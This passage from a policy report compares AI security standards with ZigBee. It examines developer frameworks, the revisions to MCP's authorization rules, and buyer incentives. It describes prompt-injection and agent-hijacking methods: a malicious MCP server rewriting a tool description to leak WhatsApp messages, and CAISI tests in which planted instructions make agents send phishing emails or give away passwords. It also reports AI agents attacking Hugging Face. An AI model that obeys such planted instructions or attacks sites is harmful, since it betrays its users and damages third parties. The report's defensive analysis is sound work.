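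So the code requires what Morgner and Benenson could not find in the IoT specifications. It is less demanding about the strongest attackers, because each developer decides whether to "expect" an operation by a foreign intelligence service. Protection against such an operation is by far the most expensive on RAND's scale.

### Is a developer's own framework a standard?

A standard must be checkable, but a company can check its own compliance. Cihon notes that firms commonly declare that they comply and face enforcement later if the claim is false. The European system likewise lets most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves.

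A framework is weak in a different way, because the company that must meet its requirements also writes, interprets and can amend them. Anthropic's change to ASL-3 may have been reasonable, since stopping a determined employee with legitimate access is extremely hard. But a company that wanted an exception to ISO/IEC 27001 would have to persuade a committee or do without the certificate.

RAND gives another reason for wanting an outside document. When a theft could harm the public, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the danger can affect people far beyond the company. A shared scale lets outsiders ask whether the company has prepared for the right attacker. RAND still accepts that companies should have their own threat models, because they know things they cannot safely publish.

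By this test, a framework that names a RAND level is close to a standard, because a qualified inspector could compare the company's defences with a public benchmark. A framework that promises "appropriate" security is only a policy. The EU code makes frameworks more like standards by specifying what they must contain and having them sent to a regulator. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them.

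Whether frameworks count as standards affects the comparison with ZigBee. If they do, frontier AI already has security standards that specify which attackers to defend against, and the companies with the most to lose from strict rules wrote them. That would be a real difference from Light Link. If they don't, frontier AI is left with official standards that contain much less about protecting weights, and with promises that each company can drop except where a law or the code applies.

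### Can a standard change what the leaders do?

Cihon argued for AI standards in 2019 largely because they could be adopted widely. International bodies already have ways to bring experts to agreement, and they don't require unanimity. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to use international standards, so a good AI standard could spread to countries that would never copy American or European law. A laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard also reveals something about its practices without publishing its research, and this could help rivals trust one another.

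When he wrote, the leading AI laboratories that worried about AI's risks were "conspicuously absent" from standards work. He urged them to hire people who understood how standards are made. He thought an individual researcher could have unusual influence, because standards bodies give weight to technical argument and their documents can gain the force of law.

A few years later, Cihon stressed that standards find it difficult to influence the leaders in a field, because they mostly spread the leaders' good practices to everyone else. His own example of success, the environmental standard ISO 14001, fits this pattern, as it was notable for reaching middle-ranking firms that did not compete on being green.

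Raising the minimum would be valuable for many kinds of AI security. A hospital's chatbot supplier would probably learn more from ETSI's 13 principles than Google would. But a few leading developers own the model weights most worth stealing. A standard that records what those companies already do will not make them safer, and if their current security is inadequate, the standard may make it seem adequate.

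Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have tried to write a standard ahead of existing practice. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns RAND's highest security level into a specification for AI data centres, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. They argue that such a standard must also let researchers work productively. A laboratory that slows its own research may fall behind. The wider project has over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

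This resembles a route that Cihon recommended, in which specialists develop a standard independently and later transfer it to an international body. It also avoids the main fault of the IoT specifications, because it defines the attacker before choosing the defences. But it is voluntary, and a developer that adopts it alone will bear costs that its competitors can avoid.

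## Has a standard for AI agents repeated ZigBee's choices?

The designers of MCP, the protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools, worked in the opposite order from the SL5 group. They published a simple standard first and settled most of its security after people had begun to use it.

David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, created MCP with his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers, and the company released it in November 2024. In Stack Overflow's podcast interview *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), he recalled his frustration at copying code and documents into an AI application and then copying the answers out again. Connecting ten applications to 100 services separately would take 1,000 links, but if each application and service supports one common protocol, it takes only 110 implementations.

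### How MCP connects a model to its tools

An AI application that supports MCP contains a *client*, which connects to one or more *servers*. A server is a program that offers tools, such as one that reads a calendar. (It may run on a distant machine or on the user's own laptop.)

Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a free afternoon next week. The client requests a list of tools from the calendar server, which returns each tool's name, required inputs and a description in ordinary language. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The client then sends the model's request to the server, which checks the calendar and returns the result for the model to read.

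A local server runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions, and outsiders cannot reach it over the internet. Soria Parra said that a login therefore matters little there, although a malicious program downloaded as a local server can still do harm. A remote server has an internet address, so unless it checks who is connecting, any stranger who finds it can list its tools and use them, including any that return a company's customer records.

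That check consists of authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which determines what they may do. The MCP specification uses "authorization" for a procedure that usually covers both.

### From no login to an optional one

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers. Soria Parra has described that version as local only. But in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, MCP's two creators also described an original method for connecting to a server over a network, so developers could build remote servers before the standard specified how to protect them.

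The March 2025 revision added rules based on OAuth, a system that lets an application use someone's account on another service without learning their password. The AI application opens a browser window, where the user logs in to the service and approves the access. The application then receives a token, a string of characters that grants limited access, and sends it with every request to the server.

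OAuth normally assumes that the application and the service have been set up to work together in advance, typically because the application's developer has registered with the service. In MCP, any client may connect to any server, so the March rules recommended *dynamic client registration*, in which a client registers itself automatically. The drawback, explained in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025), is that the service has no record of who developed the client.

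The June 2025 revision separated the server that offers the tools from the one that handles logins, so a developer could leave logins to a specialist. It also tied each token to one server. *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers* (2025), a proposal for the revision by the GitHub user localden, had described the danger of leaving tokens untied. An unofficial Spotify server could tell a client to log in at Google and ask for permission to read the user's files. The client might then get a Google token and send it to the unofficial server. Under the June rules, the client has to name the server it wants the token for, and a server has to reject tokens meant for another.

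In November 2025 the project began to favour having each client identify itself with a web address where its developer publishes the client's details. The revision also asked clients to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server, according to a summary by the login company Auth0 (2026).

The fifth version of the Model Context Protocol took effect in July 2026. The project's announcement lists six changes to authorization (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One addresses an attack that tricks a client that uses many login servers into sending one server's code to another. A login server can now attach its name to its answers, and the client must compare that name with the one it expected. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that none of the six changes is new, since companies have used the same OAuth practices for years.

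Throughout these revisions, the Model Context Protocol has kept the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", which appears in the March 2025 rules, the June 2025 text and the current *Authorization*.

Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth 2.1 as "mandatory" from March 2025, but the requirement applies only to those who choose to follow the authorization rules. Even a remote server that checks its users only "should" follow the OAuth procedure. In technical standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions, so an operator can instead issue API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs.

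### How many servers are open to strangers?

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for signs of MCP. They found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each the opening message of an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 replied as live MCP servers:

- 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.
- 2,312 (29.00%) used fixed tokens or API keys.

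A server without a login isn't necessarily unsafe. In an example from Anthropic's guidance for developers, anyone can browse a shop's product catalogue, but viewing order history requires a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, which its owners had meant for internal use and left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

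The team also tested whether servers that used OAuth used it properly. It started with the 1,118 that offered dynamic client registration and had 119 left after removing duplicates and servers it could not test. All 119 had at least one flaw, and together they had 325, nearly three per server. Problems with dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account or read private information.

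That poor result does not mean that every OAuth server has a flaw. The researchers chose only servers with dynamic registration, the feature that caused the most problems. They also had to leave out 316 servers whose owners had strict company access controls, which may well have been the best protected.

A later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested 414 public MCP servers in July 2026 and reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The matching figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which counts servers with no authentication and those with fixed tokens or keys. The 40.55% is not comparable because it excludes servers with API keys, which have authentication but lack OAuth.

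Differences in how the researchers found their servers may explain much of the remaining gap. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories, where hobby projects are common. Testing a tool also requires access to it, so open servers may be overrepresented in the audited group. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% were gone three days later. The two percentages therefore cannot show that security got worse between the studies.

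Padilla's other findings are more worrying than the missing logins. The 640 servers he confirmed had 687 tools that could run commands on the host machine with no access controls. Tests of the 414 found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including ways to tamper with a database.

Neither study covers the servers that companies run inside their own networks. Latent Space's *One Year of MCP* describes adoption inside companies as very large and mostly invisible from outside. The studies are therefore good evidence that the standard lets people publish insecure servers, but weak evidence about how secure the typical server holding valuable data is.

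### The NSA's assessment

The US National Security Agency's review, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), concludes that MCP's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model". It compares MCP with early web protocols, which also gave developers freedom and left them unsure how to use that freedom safely.

The NSA also complained that many servers that did require logins had no finer permissions, such as letting one user read records and another delete them. The specification recommended that tokens expire but did not require it, and it left most decisions about logging activity to developers. A developer might also set up an unrestricted server for harmless weather data and later reuse it for sensitive data.

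Some attacks would work even with a perfect login. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool at installation, then changed the tool's description after its second use. The new description manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. Stricter authentication on the WhatsApp server would not have helped, because the client already had permission to read the messages.

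This resembles ZigBee's shared network key, which let one insecure bulb endanger every other device on the network. In MCP, the shared element is the model, which reads text from every server the user has connected.

Soria Parra accepts that MCP makes this problem worse but argues that much of it comes from language models themselves, which receive everything as one long text with nothing to separate trustworthy parts from the rest. He said that working groups were considering stricter rules for sensitive cases, such as forbidding a client that handles health data from connecting to any other server. The NSA wants changes at every stage, including the design of the protocol. The NSA's position is stronger, at least for the WhatsApp case. No protocol can make a model ignore bad instructions, but one could require the client to ask the user again whenever a tool's description changes.

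The July 2026 version, released after the NSA's review, dealt with a related weakness. A server may now ask the user questions only while it is handling a request that the user or their AI agent started. None of the six authorization changes deals with tools that change after approval.

### How close is the match with ZigBee?

| | ZigBee Light Link | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | A joining procedure simple enough for households | A connection simple enough for any developer |
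| Who decides how much protection to add | Manufacturers, within limits set by certification | Whoever runs the server |
| Spread | More than a billion ZigBee devices of all kinds | 400 million software downloads a month by July 2026 |
| First major repair | ZigBee 3.0, more than three years later | OAuth rules, four months later |
| Older versions | Bulbs can keep a leaked key for life | Outdated features stay for at least a year |

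MCP spread for much the same reason as Light Link. In a conference talk reported by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, Soria Parra said that developers adopted it because writing the same connections over and over was miserable. They are the equivalent of the dimmer makers whom the ZigBee Alliance hoped to attract. (The download figure, from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), overstates the number of people who chose MCP, since OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes it automatically.)

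Both standards also carried a design from a safe setting into a riskier one. Touchlink controlled lights with unprotected messages designed to send electricity prices. MCP's first version suited programs on one person's computer, but developers then put servers on the open internet. The weak security may have come from a change of use as much as from a race to market. In their accounts, MCP's creators don't suggest that they considered a login for the first version and dropped it to save time.

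The biggest difference is that Light Link required weak security, while MCP only allows it. A Light Link bulb could not pass certification without touchlink and the publicly known fallback key, so even a careful manufacturer had to include them. Someone who runs an MCP server can add a login, follow every recommendation and still comply fully with the standard. Customers can therefore choose a well-protected server, an option that buyers of Light Link bulbs did not have. MCP also has no shared master key, and a stolen token normally gives access to one user's account on one server.

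Old weaknesses are also easier to remove from software than from ceiling lights, but MCP still has some. The most common flaws that Zhou and colleagues found come from dynamic client registration, which the project has marked as outdated but keeps for login servers that do not support the newer method.

The new check on a login server's name has a gap for the same reason. An MCP client skips the check if the login server leaves out its name and has never announced that it will include it. If the server has announced this, the client must reject an answer without the name. This makes the gap less dangerous than Light Link's fallback key, which an attacker could force devices to use. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a later version.

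In the July release, the maintainers broke compatibility by removing the exchange of messages that used to open every connection, mainly to make large services easier to run. Developers had ten weeks to prepare between the locked draft and the final text. The ZigBee Alliance could not have made such a change to light bulbs already installed in homes. For future changes, the new policy requires at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it.

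Revising a standard quickly helps only where somebody installs the new version. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. An abandoned server can keep running under the 2025 rules, much as an unpatched ZigBee bulb stays in use, although the server's host can at least switch it off.

Outsiders also have more chance to influence the Model Context Protocol (MCP) than they had with ZigBee. Anyone may join MCP's group on authorization without paying or seeking approval, whereas only the ZigBee Alliance's highest-paying members had a final vote. Anthropic has given the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. But MCP's creators told Latent Space that people who offered opinions without doing any work would very likely be ignored. The maintainers at a 2026 roundtable held by the Agentic AI Foundation came from Amazon's cloud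 business, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies that sell AI products still have a large say in what goes into the standard.

### Who asked for better security?

Much of the visible pressure came from companies that sell login systems and from the businesses that use them. Aaron Parecki, who wrote a post calling for the separation that the June 2025 version made, is director of identity standards at Okta, one of the largest such companies. He argued that an employer expects to control which staff can use which applications and to withdraw access at any time. The March rules combined the tool server with the login server, which made that awkward. Latent Space's notes on MCP's first year say that the March version was not ready for large companies and that the June version fixed this.

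The proposal for the June revision had the more modest aim of making OAuth simpler so that developers would make fewer mistakes. In the discussion that followed, a provider of MCP servers asked for strict checks on which server a token was for. Without them, criminals could copy the provider's server, trick customers into connecting to the copy, and use the customers' tokens on the real server. The provider had a direct reason to want a stricter standard because its own customers would be the victims.

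The same discussion contains a rare public record of adoption being put ahead of security. Morgner and Benenson had to infer such trade-offs from ZigBee's finished design. One participant suggested that, by default, a client should accept only a login server at the same web address as the tool server. He acknowledged that this would constrain many servers, but thought it the strongest protection. Another replied that smaller operators would need outside login providers and that the rule would "hinder broader adoption of the MCP protocol". The June version did not impose the rule. The objection was reasonable, since outside providers are often safer than a login system built by an inexperienced developer.

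Companies also got their own feature, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets an administrator approve a server once for the whole organisation. Employees then reach the server through their existing work login. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June 2026 that the feature was stable, and explained that repeated requests for consent were among the biggest difficulties for companies. Okta, which led the work on the underlying protocol, named Ramp, Webflow and HubSpot among the customers in a trial (Okta, 2026).

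So the companies were asking for less trouble as well as more control, and because this feature gave them both, it is hard to say how strongly they would have asked for security alone. Okta's role resembles Certicom's in ZigBee's smart-meter standard. In each case, a supplier that stood to earn money from strong security did much of the work of getting it into the standard.

The project did not always respond quickly to such requests. In a November post, the developer peteski22 (2025) complained of a "pattern of dismissal". When someone proposed letting one server handle many users, for example, they were told to run a separate copy for each.

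### Why is authorization still optional?

A search found no direct explanation from the maintainers, but their other remarks suggest several reasons. Local servers have little use for OAuth, and some remote ones offer only public information. The creators also prefer to start with a minimal protocol. They told Latent Space that "adding is easy" and removing is hard, so they waited for practical problems before adding rules. By this reasoning, a mistaken requirement would have been worse than a missing one, because developers would have built on it.

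The Model Context Protocol project's advice to developers is firmer than its rules. Its guide "strongly" recommends authorization for some servers, including those that handle personal data such as emails and those in companies with strict access controls. ZigBee 3.0 included no such guidance for manufacturers about touchlink.

These reasons justify letting a weather server work without a login, but not a remote server that holds private emails. The maintainers have already described the cases where authorization matters, and could require it in those cases without affecting the rest.

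But stricter wording alone might not change much. Anyone can put a server online without having it certified, and the owners of the exposed customer database had left it open by mistake. The standard toolkits for building servers could do more. If they did not let a remote server start without a login unless the developer had declared its data public, a similar oversight would not expose the data.

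## How do buyers of AI services differ from IoT consumers?

MCP's login rules improved partly because companies asked for changes, whereas smart bulb buyers never asked the ZigBee Alliance for anything similar. The first premise of the ZigBee argument is that buyers cannot judge security and so do not pay for it. That premise may not apply to AI if organisations with lawyers and security staff buy most AI services. But AI buyers range from someone with a free chatbot account to the US Defense Department, and they vary widely in how much they can find out about security.

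### Four kinds of buyer

Individual users of AI services are in much the same position as the owner of a smart bulb. They can tell whether a chatbot's answers are useful, but not who can read their stored conversations or whether a malicious web page could take over their assistant. They accept the provider's terms or go without. They can switch more easily than a bulb owner, since moving to a rival chatbot takes a few minutes, but this only gives providers a reason to fix the faults that users notice.

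If a provider's claims are false, individuals mostly depend on others to act. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes two lawsuits that the states announced on 23 November. They allege that the companies behind the Grok chatbot told users its safeguards worked while it was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. The allegations are unproven and concern safety rather than security, but they raise the familiar complaint that users had only the seller's word to rely on.

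Software developers who build products on other companies' models can run their own tests before choosing one. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of competing models. Changing models there may take only a small edit to the code, though instructions tuned for the old model may need more work. Developers usually get standard terms. If something goes wrong, part of the loss falls on the developer's customers, who may not know which model they are using.

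Companies that buy AI for their staff can ask for audit reports, send questionnaires and negotiate. Switching is harder once a model is part of daily work, but large firms do it. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model it had adapted from one of Alibaba's.

Governments can do all this and also run their own laboratories. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for security and publishes the results. Governments can also demand special terms, but they don't always use that power to ask for more security. The 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic was about limits on how the department could use the company's models. It concerned safety rather than defence against attackers, so it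 isn't evidence that governments reward or neglect security.

| Buyer | Can observe | Can demand | Ease of switching | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-bulb owner | Whether the light works | Little beyond a warranty | Low: new hub and bulbs | The household, neighbours and strangers |
| Individual AI user | Quality of answers, provider's claims | Standard terms only | High | The user and other people |
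| Software developer | Results of its own tests | Usually standard terms | Often high | The developer and its customers |
| Company | Audit reports, questionnaires, its own tests | Data-handling terms, sometimes compensation | Moderate to low | The company, its customers, sometimes the provider |
| Government | All of these, plus results from state laboratories | Special terms | Low | The public |

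Companies and governments that buy AI services seem closer to the electricity utilities that bought ZigBee smart meters than to households. In the earlier worked example's terms, they should have a higher *q*, the share of buyers who recognise good security, and a higher *b*, the loss that security saves the buyer. Individuals who buy AI services differ from bulb owners mainly in how easily they can leave.

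### Repairing a service and repairing a bulb

Most AI services run on the provider's machines. If researchers find a way to make a chatbot leak private data, the provider can update the service overnight for every customer. Philips could not update a bulb that had never connected to a hub, so a bad early decision is less permanent in an AI service than in ZigBee.

However, easy repair strengthens the incentive to ship early that Anderson described. A provider that knows it can patch every customer within days has less reason to delay a launch to fix flaws, and attackers can exploit those flaws until the patch arrives.

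Central control also means that a break-in at an AI provider could expose all its customers at once, whereas the light-bulb worm would have had to spread from lamp to lamp. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Opet (2025), makes this argument about online software in general. Companies used to run software in many environments, each with its own security practices, which limited how far any one breach could reach.

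Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download a copy and run it. The developer can release a safer version later but cannot replace the copies people already have. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also notes that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. In this respect, a downloaded model resembles an unpatched smart bulb, but the model's owner probably has the skills to replace it.

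### What companies check before they buy

A company checking an AI provider's security will probably start with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes and assesses the provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. Every SOC 2 report covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data correctly. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

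The buyer may also ask for a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It then sends questionnaires on topics such as encryption, staff access and past breaches. The contract may specify where the provider stores data, how long the provider keeps it, how soon the provider must report a breach, and whether the provider may train models on the buyer's data.

These are sensible things to ask of a payroll company, and an AI provider also needs good passwords and locked server rooms. But these checks were designed to examine an organisation and its computers, and an AI model can fail even when neither has been compromised.

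One example is agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something harmful. The attacker doesn't need to break into the provider's network, so every control in the SOC 2 report can work as intended while an agent reads an invoice containing hidden instructions and sends the customer's files to the attacker.

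Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 requires an auditor to attempt such an attack. They also don't require the provider to show that nobody has poisoned the training data, or to name the attackers who should be unable to steal the weights. A provider may include some of these matters in its audit, and a careful buyer can ask about them in a questionnaire. But the buyer has to know what to ask, and must rely mostly on the provider's own answers.

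CAISI tests for hijacking by running a model as an agent in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It plants an attack in one of them and counts how often the agent carries out the attacker's task. A large bank could build a similar test, but a dentist's practice buying an AI receptionist could not. Company buyers therefore may not know much more about the model than smart bulb owners know about their bulbs, although they know much more about the provider as an organisation.

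### Seals that attract the wrong customers

Certificates can also mislead about what they do cover. Anderson and Moore based their warning about website seals on early work by Benjamin Edelman. The published version, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), gives lower figures than they quoted but reaches the same conclusion.

Edelman compared data on which of about half a million popular websites held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with test results from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up at each site with a fresh email address to count the junk mail, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

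A seal should make a visitor more confident only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports and collected its fees from the sites it certified. Anybody could get the seal, and dubious sites gained the most from it. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

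TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, answering that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The comparison is mismatched too, since TRUSTe's rules were about privacy and did not forbid a site from sending hundreds of emails a week. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of decency, and TRUSTe used that impression to sell it. A buyer who takes a SOC 2 report as proof that a model is hard to hijack makes the same mistake.

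Sites with the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal did better. Only 3 of 287 failed, or about 1%, though the numbers are too small to establish that the seal was better than none. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and had a backlog of them. It later closed the programme to newcomers, and Edelman suspected that too few sites had wanted to join, which would mean that sites preferred the less reliable seal.

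### Compliance reports in 2026

In SOC 2, as in TRUSTe's scheme, the company being examined pays the examiner. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing compliance reports, of faking its clients' compliance. According to DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, the company fabricated evidence, wrote conclusions that audit firms merely signed, and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they complied fully.

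Delve denies this. It says that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors write the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It later offered customers free repeat audits. The accusations are unproven and come from an unnamed source, but a buyer holding one of the disputed reports cannot tell from the document who is right. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if the certificates they relied on turn out to be flawed.

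Accountants themselves provide better evidence of a wider problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that some firms rely too heavily on outside compliance software. Different clients may then get identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, which breaks professional standards. The AICPA has told the reviewers who check accounting firms that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where they see warning signs, they may compare about five. The article gives no figure for how many reports are affected.

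An attack in the same month showed that buyers of AI software may learn little from a certificate. LiteLLM makes a widely used tool for connecting programs to more than 100 AI models. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of its software package, designed to steal passwords and access keys. The attackers had gained access through a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases. The package site blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

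LiteLLM's website described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified, according to TechInformed, which cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certification. A sounder audit might or might not have caught the problems that LiteLLM blamed for the attack, which included permanent release credentials and a scanner that it had not pinned to a known version. Customers who ran their own copies of LiteLLM were worse off in this attack than those who used the hosted version, which was unaffected because it did not use the malicious packages.

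LiteLLM announced within a week that it would seek new certificates through one of Delve's competitors and find independent auditors. The company was in trouble and evidently thought that customers cared about certificates, but it is harder to tell whether they care about the security behind them.

### A bank that wanted more

Even JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, seems unable to get all the security it wants from its suppliers, though it should have as much influence over them as any private buyer. In his letter, Opet complains that companies often have "little choice" but to depend on a small group of leading providers, because many now sell their software only as an online service. He writes that competition among those providers has led them to put new features ahead of security. In the previous three years, several of the bank's suppliers had suffered incidents, and the bank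 had to cut off some that attackers had compromised.

Opet asks for products that are secure by default and for continuous evidence that controls are working, instead of annual compliance checks.

One of his examples is an AI service that connects to the company's email to organise people's calendars. An access token lets the service read messages, so an attacker who compromises the service can read them too. MCP makes this kind of connection easy. The bank can't solve the problem just by choosing a good AI model, because the weak point may be a small company whose product sits between the model and the mailbox.

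The letter is one buyer's account, written to put pressure on suppliers, and it covers online software in general. It does not say what JPMorganChase would pay for better security or which products the bank had refused to buy. Still, the bank probably would not have published its complaints if it could have got what it wanted in private negotiations.

A buyer can know exactly what security a product lacks and buy it anyway, as with Windows. A bank may keep an insecure supplier because its staff need the service and the alternatives are no better. Opet calls on other customers to reject these connections until something better exists. The electricity utilities had more success by writing down common requirements before they bought their meters.

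### Would a cautious company pay more?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more hopeful about company buyers. They argue that insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks can turn AI risk into a financial cost, and so give developers a reason to reduce it. They value an AI project by its average return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

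*RAV* is the risk-adjusted value, *E*(*X*) is the expected return, and *σ*(*X*) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the return could vary. *λ* is how strongly the buyer dislikes risk.

Suppose a company expects an AI agent to save it $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $600,000, and *λ* is 0.5. The agent is then worth $700,000 a year to the company. If a more secure agent halves the standard deviation, the value rises to $850,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to $150,000 more a year for it.

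The calculation works only if the company knows that the second agent is less risky. If it cannot tell, it will apply the same penalty to both agents and buy the cheaper one, which brings back the lemons problem. Tomei and colleagues also point out that enthusiasm for AI can make firms underestimate both *λ* and *σ*. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society, and the formula omits harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it.

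Companies do seem to apply some such penalty. Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to adoption, and say that some AI providers have kept up their sales by offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain legal losses. An indemnity moves part of the loss from the buyer to the seller, who can do more to prevent it. However, the best-known AI indemnities cover copyright claims, so they give providers no particular reason to prevent hijacking.

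America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* reports that many organisations give the lack of strong security standards as a reason for delaying or abandoning AI agents. It considers the problem worst in US government agencies, and quotes CAISI's view that such concerns "hinder adoption today". The institute is an advocacy group relaying other people's findings, and a manager who dislikes a project for several reasons may well mention security first. But the claim is plausible, and it would distinguish these buyers from ZigBee's, who don't seem to have put off buying bulbs because of the protocol's encryption keys.

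Refusing to buy rewards a secure provider only if that provider can prove it is secure. Otherwise every seller loses the same sale, and none gains by spending more on security. Still, losing business for the same reason gives sellers a motive to agree on a credible standard, a motive that ZigBee's members apparently never had.

### What the spending figures show

Purchases would be better evidence than stated worries. The payments company Ramp tracks what its business customers spend on AI. According to Nolan, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in July 2026 and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had risen 1.1 percentage points in a month and OpenAI's had risen 0.23.

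We can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic's reputation for caution contributed to its lead, because the companies' models also differ in price, coding ability and much else. Fable 5, then thought to be the most advanced model on the market, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. They may be even less willing to pay for security, because they can see better answers but mostly can't see better security. That is only a guess, since a company might care far more about avoiding a data breach than about getting a better summary.

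Changes in buyers' behavior after an incident could be more informative. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents using its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Independent reviewers estimated that roughly 700 agents were involved. Nolan's report on the reviewers' findings came out in late August, so Ramp's July figures cannot show how buyers reacted to those findings.

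A week after malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared, the package still had almost 3.5 million downloads in a day, so users had not abandoned it en masse. Without a figure from before the attack, we can't tell whether downloads fell, and automated systems probably account for many of them.

The Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* suggests that customers and investors may even reward the wrong behaviour. A company that discloses that criminals have misused its model risks its valuation and reputation, while competitors that keep quiet lose nothing. The essay offers no data for this, but the incentive it describes is real. It would make reactions to known incidents a poor guide to what buyers think of security, because buyers can punish only the incidents they hear about.

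### Cheap models that are easier to hijack

The spread of Chinese open-weight models is the most useful natural test so far of whether AI buyers reward security, because a government laboratory warned about the security of some of these models and buyers could have taken the warning into account.

In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated setting, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

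Some buyers may have discounted the announcement because it was openly partisan about "American vs. adversary AI". According to the announcement, one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most of that growth came before the warning, so it doesn't show that buyers ignored it.

A public warning from the US government did not stop the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter. Quartz (2026) reports that these models handled 4.5% of the site's token traffic in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026, American companies on the site sent them more than 30% of their tokens every week. In one week in July, the share was 57%, according to Fortune (2026).

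Buyers say they choose Chinese models because they are cheaper. An OpenRouter analyst told Quartz that these models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* repeats a report that Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants, cut the cost of running its models by 90% when it switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek.

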